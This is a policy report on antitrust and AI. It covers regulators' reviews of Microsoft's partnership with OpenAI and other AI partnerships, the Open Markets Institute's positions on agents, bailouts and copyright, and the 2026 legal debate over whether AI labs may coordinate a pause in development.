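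The European Commission started its review after the boardroom crisis. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, announced that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. According to The Decoder, she added that "the story is not over," because her staff were still examining exclusivity clauses in the contract. That examination was close to the fallback the institute and its allies had suggested.

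The CMA's decision took 15 months and was the most revealing. The CMA believed that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and Microsoft admitted this. But the CMA had not challenged the 2019 deal because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in the UK, and by 2023 it was too late to review that deal. The CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gone from influencing OpenAI's commercial policy to controlling it. In March 2025 the CMA decided that this had not happened.

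The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the boardroom crisis. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of Altman's firing and little direct contact with the board. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the board. The institute and its allies were right that Microsoft had influence, but it was not in charge, as they had claimed it was.

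They were closer to the truth about computing power. The CMA found that Microsoft's control over OpenAI's computers let it put "significant pressure" on the company, which could affect OpenAI's incentive to act independently. Microsoft's conduct as a supplier had made it harder for OpenAI to sell its products and to work with some businesses that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI also consulted Microsoft about a joint project with a company whose software competed with Microsoft's, and the project didn't go ahead. The CMA removed the details from the published decision, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft stopped it.

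ITIF's *Comments to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority on Microsoft's Partnership* (2023) had argued from the start that UK merger law didn't cover Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The CMA eventually agreed, partly because the companies had loosened their contract six weeks before the decision. ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reported that Joel Bamford, who signed the decision, warned that it addressed only jurisdiction and did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

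The British and German cases failed in much the same way. When Microsoft gained its influence over OpenAI, OpenAI was too small in either country for anyone to review the deal. By the time OpenAI was big enough, Microsoft had long held that influence. Von Thun and Hanley propose that the EU replace its "decisive influence" test with "material influence", but that change would not have helped here, because Germany and the UK already used the lower test. They also suggest following Australia's plan to let its regulator review a series of small acquisitions together, which is a better model for this problem.

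The Inflection deal exposed a similar gap. The European Commission decided that it was a merger but was too small for EU review, and a recent court ruling prevented national authorities from referring it to the Commission. The Bundeskartellamt (2024) called it a de facto takeover but found that it fell below Germany's thresholds as well. The CMA did have jurisdiction, but it cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to do much harm.

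That was the only AI partnership case in which the CMA considered the effect on competition. The authority dropped its review of Amazon and Anthropic because Anthropic's UK sales were too low. In November 2024 it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. It had earlier found that Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral did not qualify for review either.

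The FTC's inquiry was a study, which allowed the agency to demand documents but could not end in a penalty. Its staff published their report in January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. They worried that the partnerships could restrict other companies' access to computing power and engineers, make it costly for developers to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that nobody else had. The institute had raised the same concerns, but the staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

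The US Justice Department came closer to the separation that Lynn wanted. In its search case against Google, it at first asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI developers. By March 2025 it was asking only for notice of future investments. In May, the press reported that the department was also investigating Google's hiring of the founders of Character.AI, a chatbot developer. By the end of 2025, no authority had blocked or unwound an AI partnership.

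### Did the partners stop competing?

The institute and its allies had written that OpenAI and Anthropic might one day have threatened the technology giants, but "this is not the path we are on." The two developers now make the highest-ranked models, and OpenAI competes with Microsoft for the same customers. In August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for businesses aimed at Microsoft's market. In 2024 it agreed to put ChatGPT on Apple's devices, and in 2025 it reportedly charged much less for its best models for business than Microsoft did for similar products.

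OpenAI also became less dependent on Microsoft. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up most of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing power but kept a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business first. OpenAI later signed cloud contracts with CoreWeave and Google. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal.

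The October agreement also settled the question of the 49%. OpenAI's for-profit arm became a more conventional company, and Microsoft received about 27% of it. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services and kept its API, through which other businesses build on its models, exclusively on Azure. The companies are less closely tied than in 2023, but Microsoft is still a major owner and supplier.

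The evidence that Microsoft held back is stronger. The October agreement allowed it to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most work, alone or with other partners. Microsoft would hardly have needed that permission unless the earlier contract had restricted it. For years its own models were mostly small, such as the Phi series. It did not begin public tests of MAI-1-preview, a large model it had trained itself, until August 2025. Mustafa Suleyman, the former Inflection chief executive whom Microsoft had hired, led the team that built the model.

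But a company can fall behind in AI without a partnership. Meta made no investments in independent model developers between 2019 and 2025, and it had no model in the top three in November 2026 either. Google owned part of Anthropic and still built one of the three best models. If owning a stake in a competitor strongly discouraged companies from building their own models, Google should have been among the first to slow down. Microsoft's case gives the institute's prediction some support, but Google's gives it very little.

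### The case for the deals

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks regulators have misunderstood these partnerships from the beginning. *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) describes them as an efficient division of labor. OpenAI is good at inventing models, and Microsoft has the money and data centers to run them. Training a leading model is so expensive and risky that venture capitalists may not fund it, and a company with no revenue can't easily sell shares to the public. Barnett argues that if regulators had prevented these deals, the tech giants might have been the only companies able to build large models.

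Barnett also doubts that Microsoft could use OpenAI to dominate AI. Microsoft did not have exclusive access to OpenAI's models, as the Apple deal showed, so any attempt to keep them from everyone else had failed. It also invested in many other AI companies, including OpenAI's competitor Mistral. (Barnett puts the total number of companies at about 96 in his text but 25 in a table.) In December 2025 ChatGPT had about 75% of the American chatbot market and Microsoft's Copilot had 9.4%.

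This rests on an old argument from Robert Bork and other critics of antitrust enforcement. They argue that a company with a monopoly over one necessary input can already charge as much as its customers will bear for the finished product, so it gains nothing extra by taking over the next stage of production. Barnett accepts an exception where a company uses its position to shut out competitors that are at least as efficient. He thinks Microsoft's treatment of Netscape, an early web browser that threatened Windows, may have been such a case. The exception matters because the institute similarly fears that Big Tech companies will use partnerships to control companies that could replace them. Barnett himself points out that chatbots now compete with Google's search engine.

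Much of his evidence of OpenAI's freedom comes from 2024 and 2025, after Microsoft had begun to relax its terms. For more than five years before January 2025, OpenAI had to rely on Microsoft for its computing power, and the CMA found that this gave Microsoft real leverage. OpenAI's freedom at the end of 2025 therefore can't show that the earlier terms were harmless.

Barnett challenges critics to name a realistic alternative that would have brought OpenAI to market as quickly. That is hard to do for 2019, when OpenAI had no product that the public wanted and few other investors would have risked $1 billion on it. By 2023 there was an alternative, because Amazon invested billions in Anthropic, apparently without insisting on being its only cloud provider. Developers needed the giants' money, as Barnett says, but Amazon's deal suggests they could have had it without exclusivity. A regulator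 could have banned exclusive cloud terms and left the investments alone, which is close to what von Thun and Hanley proposed and much less than the full separation Lynn wanted.

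## Positions on AI agents, public money and a coordinated slowdown, 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what to put in its AI Action Plan, a strategy for keeping the United States ahead in AI. The Open Markets Institute proposed its own plan in March, in *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025). The institute accused the administration of confusing innovation with protecting Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple, and argued that the "oligopolization of the AI market hurts innovation far more than regulation does."

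The institute cited research finding that dominant companies innovate less than startups because their bureaucracies avoid risk, and added that dominant companies buy up promising competitors. It gave no comparable estimate of the costs of regulation, so it had evidence for only one side of the comparison.

### Public computing, open models and copyright

The institute asked the government to build public computing capacity and give startups and universities affordable access to it. That capacity could come from more supercomputers like the Department of Energy's or from a network of smaller facilities. The institute also wanted public investment in open-source AI whose developers disclose the model's weights and training data. Many developers of open-weight models would not qualify, because they publish the weights but not the data.

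The submission repeated the call to regulate the cloud as a utility, on the political ground that a private company should not have the power to decide which customers to cut off. Amazon had removed WikiLeaks from its cloud under pressure from a senator, and had suspended Parler, a right-wing social network, after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

The institute wants AI companies to get permission before they train on anyone's copyrighted work. The companies argue that American law allows such copying as fair use, a defense the institute called "flimsy." Three months later, federal judges in California accepted that defense for AI training in cases against Anthropic and Meta, though one judge warned that such copying will often be illegal. Barnett sees little basis for antitrust action against AI companies but is an ally of the institute on copyright, favoring stronger enforcement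 of intellectual property rights to support investment in creative work.

A consent rule could also strengthen the companies the institute wants to weaken, because Google can afford to license a newspaper's archive and the volunteers behind an open-source model may not be able to. Courtney Radsch sees a related danger in the tools publishers use to block AI crawlers or charge them per visit. According to a May 2026 summary of her argument in the Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter*, these tools could help publishers get paid but could also create new chokepoints if a few infrastructure companies control them.

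### Whom a shopping agent works for

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks for its user, such as comparing flights and paying for one. Sally Hubbard, a senior fellow at the Open Markets Institute, examined who controls these agents in a June 2026 report. According to *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, the institute's release about the report, she wants policymakers to ensure either that agents work for their users or that users know when an agent is working for a corporation. Her question differs from whether an AI does what humans intend, because an agent could do exactly what its maker intended and still cheat the customer.

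Hubbard recommends applying fiduciary duties, the legal duties of loyalty that bind lawyers and real estate agents, to AI agents that do similar work. Suppose an AI shopping agent finds two equally good airline tickets. One costs $300 and pays the agent's owner nothing, while the other costs $340 and pays the owner a $25 commission. With no duty to the traveler, the owner has a reason to steer her to the second ticket, even though it costs her $40 more. A human agent with a duty of loyalty couldn't tell the airline that she would have paid $400, and couldn't keep the commission without her informed consent.

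A rule that required only disclosure would be much weaker. The owner could still recommend the $340 ticket as long as it mentioned somewhere that airlines pay it, and many travelers would click past the notice.

The duty would be hard to enforce, because a traveler who never sees the $300 ticket has no reason to complain. Hubbard also calls for transparency and audits, and the duty would probably fail without them. If commissions disappeared, the loyal agent's owner might charge a subscription, and some people would prefer a free agent that sometimes costs them $40.

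A fiduciary duty would bind a startup's agent as much as Google's, so it would be useful even if the market for agents turns out to be competitive. But Hubbard expects the big companies to build agents into products that already dominate their markets, and she wants rules to stop them from shutting out rivals. The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, published in November 2026, likewise warns that agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies.

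One example of the struggle over access is Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity's Comet browser can buy products on Amazon without the customer visiting the site, so Amazon loses the chance to show her advertisements or collect data about her. Amazon called Comet an "intruder" that disguised itself as a person using Google's Chrome browser, and Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying. In January 2026, Jack FitzGerald noted in the Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* that Amazon has its own shopping agent and reserves "sole discretion" to refuse others, even if they identify themselves.

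FitzGerald proposed that Amazon admit all agents on equal terms, as telephone companies had to connect their competitors. A neutral body would certify that agents are secure, so that Amazon couldn't use security as a pretext for excluding them. Agents do need such checks, since Perplexity got around Amazon's technical block within 24 hours. FitzGerald would apply the same rules to companies like OpenAI, which might also favor advertisers or let their service get worse once they dominate the market.

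This is hard to reconcile with the institute's view that publishers should be free to refuse AI companies access. The difference is presumably size, because a newspaper that blocks a crawler doesn't control the market for news. A law based on that difference would have to set the size at which a website loses the right to refuse.

### Bailouts and circular financing

The institute has asked for public money to create alternatives to the technology giants, but it opposes using public money to rescue them. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could guarantee loans for AI infrastructure, as Common Dreams reported in *Warning Against Taxpayer Bailout for Big Tech*. A guarantee lowers the interest rate because taxpayers repay the lenders if the borrower can't. OpenAI soon said it was not seeking one.

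Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the institute, argued against any bailout of Big Tech in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* in May 2026. He thinks the AI boom looks like a bubble because companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers despite revenues he considers weak, some of their accounting inflates profits and hides risk, and share prices no longer reflect earnings. His point about revenue may soon be outdated, since AI companies' sales have been growing fast.

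Other critics of the boom point to circular financing, in which an investment comes back to the investor as sales. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which promises to spend $8 billion of it on that company's cloud. The cloud company can then report $8 billion in sales that it funded. Tech Policy Press's *What Regulators Should Do About the AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* notes that the FTC documented such spending commitments but did not examine how they create an appearance of demand. In *Investigate Circular Spending Deals Across the AI Supply Chain*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wants investigators to separate sound investments from "round-tripping," or sham trades meant to inflate results. The $8 billion deal is not a sham if the developer uses the cloud services to serve paying customers. If those customers never come,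 the cloud company loses both its future sales and the value of its investment.

Scherer would let failed AI companies go through ordinary bankruptcy. Shareholders would lose their money, and a court could keep the data centers running while it looked for a new owner. A failing bank can't wait for a court to find a buyer, because its depositors rush to withdraw their money and payments stop. Scherer concludes that AI companies can fail without threatening the core of the financial system.

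*Brace for Impact*, a later and more alarming report by the Open Markets Institute and Americans for Financial Reform, describes weaknesses in the financial system that could turn an AI crash into the next financial crisis. The two reports are compatible if the danger lies with the lenders rather than the AI companies. But Scherer himself stresses how much of the money comes from private credit funds and other lenders outside the banking system. If their losses were large enough, the government could refuse to save OpenAI and still come under pressure to save its lenders.

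Without strict merger control, letting AI developers go bankrupt in a crash could also leave the industry more concentrated than before, which should particularly bother the institute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would probably be among the companies with the most cash to buy a failed developer's chips and models.

In November 2026, when Nvidia's shares fell, watchdog groups again urged Congress to rule out a bailout, according to Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’* (2026). AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* goes further and counts the government's existing tax credits and direct investments in AI companies as the start of a bailout. This stretches AI Now's own definition of a bailout as support to prevent a collapse, because the industry was still growing.

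### Why an agreed pause may be illegal

The institute had warned for years that AI companies were too close to one another. In 2026, some of those companies asked for legal protection so they could coordinate a slowdown in AI development.

In June Anthropic published an essay about AI systems that could design their own successors without human help. The company said it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets "pace" as controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed. The think tank IFP calls the term vague and warns that any decision to slow AI should not be taken lightly, though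 it supports some preparation.

*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. The case for a coordinated slowdown is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the research and laws that should keep them safe, and that a company that stops alone mostly lets someone else take the lead.

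In a simple game with invented scores, two companies score 3 each if both pause and 2 each if both race. If only one pauses, it scores 1 and the other scores 4. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and score 2, although both would prefer 3. A binding agreement to pause would solve this, but binding agreements between competitors face the most suspicion under antitrust law.

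Nicholas Felstead (2026), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues in the Lawfare article *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that companies that promised one another not to develop or release new models might be making an agreement to limit output. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason," which weighs their benefits to competition against the harm. But courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se," whatever the justification.

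Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be a defense. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but companies can't be sure of that.

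The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Under a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would stop work on it, and other developers would stop work on similar models until someone had fixed the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A contract among the companies to stop together carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each company and the same outside auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still halt another company's product. Felstead observes that the commitments, verification and penalties that make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists.

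Losing such a case would be expensive because successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. If a pause cost 10 million subscribers $20 each, the companies could owe $600 million rather than $200 million. On September 21, nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers.

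### The fight over an exemption

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Narrower proposals were already in Congress. A July bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would protect AI companies that share information about threats, Mills reports. Protecting companies that warn each other about a dangerous capability is a much smaller step than letting them agree on when to release their products. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill.

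Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) gave the institute's side of the dispute in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly on October 7. They called the request for an exemption a "ruse," but they did not reject safety talks and proposed a way to structure them "until real leadership arrives in Washington."

In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout, a law professor and prominent member of the anti-monopoly school, makes a broader case against three industry requests: immunity from antitrust law, a special regulator for AI, and federal preemption, which would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. She argues that companies can share safety information without colluding, and that a cartel would escape the pressure that lawsuits put on each company separately. She also argues that preemption would remove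 a safeguard, because state attorneys general can still act if the industry captures the federal government.

Teachout relies heavily on liability. She reasons that investors wouldn't fund a company that honestly told them its product might destroy civilization. But AI executives have given such warnings in public for years, and investors have kept funding their companies. Liability is also a weaker deterrent against the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A company worth $1 trillion would lose no more from a $10 trillion judgment than from a $1 trillion one.

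The Trump administration also opposed the exemption. It called the request "moat-digging," meaning the leading companies wanted protection from competitors. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

A slowdown would protect the leading AI companies if it also held back everyone behind them. If only the top American companies paused, they would quickly lose their advantage, because open-weight models are only months behind. Anthropic says a useful pause must include well-resourced developers in several countries, because otherwise the least careful ones could catch up. The administration's suspicion is therefore reasonable even if the companies are sincere.

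Amodei's more detailed plan relies less on agreement among the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Felstead points out that obeying such a law is not a conspiracy, so the law would largely remove the antitrust problem. But David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

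### Guidance instead of an exemption

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead argues that uncertainty about the law discourages even cooperation that courts would probably allow, though he does not ask for a general exemption. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason, but the companies also had secrets to protect, so the example is weak evidence for his argument.

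Felstead's remedies mostly extend existing laws. One statute requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. He would add an exception for temporary, reviewable pauses linked to specific dangers. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cybersecurity threats without breaking antitrust law, and Congress could do the same for AI risks. The Justice Department and the FTC could also replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against withdrawing them.

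In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November survey of antitrust specialists, most respondents opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One respondent warned that if safety could excuse harm to competition, other social goals would soon be used as excuses too. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, has asked the agencies for guidance on joint safety testing. ProMarket, a competition policy publication, warns that an AI security coalition could become a front for a cartel, and recommends that companies ask the Justice Department to review their plans in advance. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

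Teachout and Felstead largely agree on sharing safety information, and both favor new safety laws. Teachout thinks companies can share this information without colluding, Felstead wants the law to be clearer that they can, and neither wants a blanket exemption. A pause before Congress has passed any new safety laws is the difficult case. Guidance from federal agencies can reassure companies that those agencies won't sue, but it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and it would not have prevented the September lawsuit.
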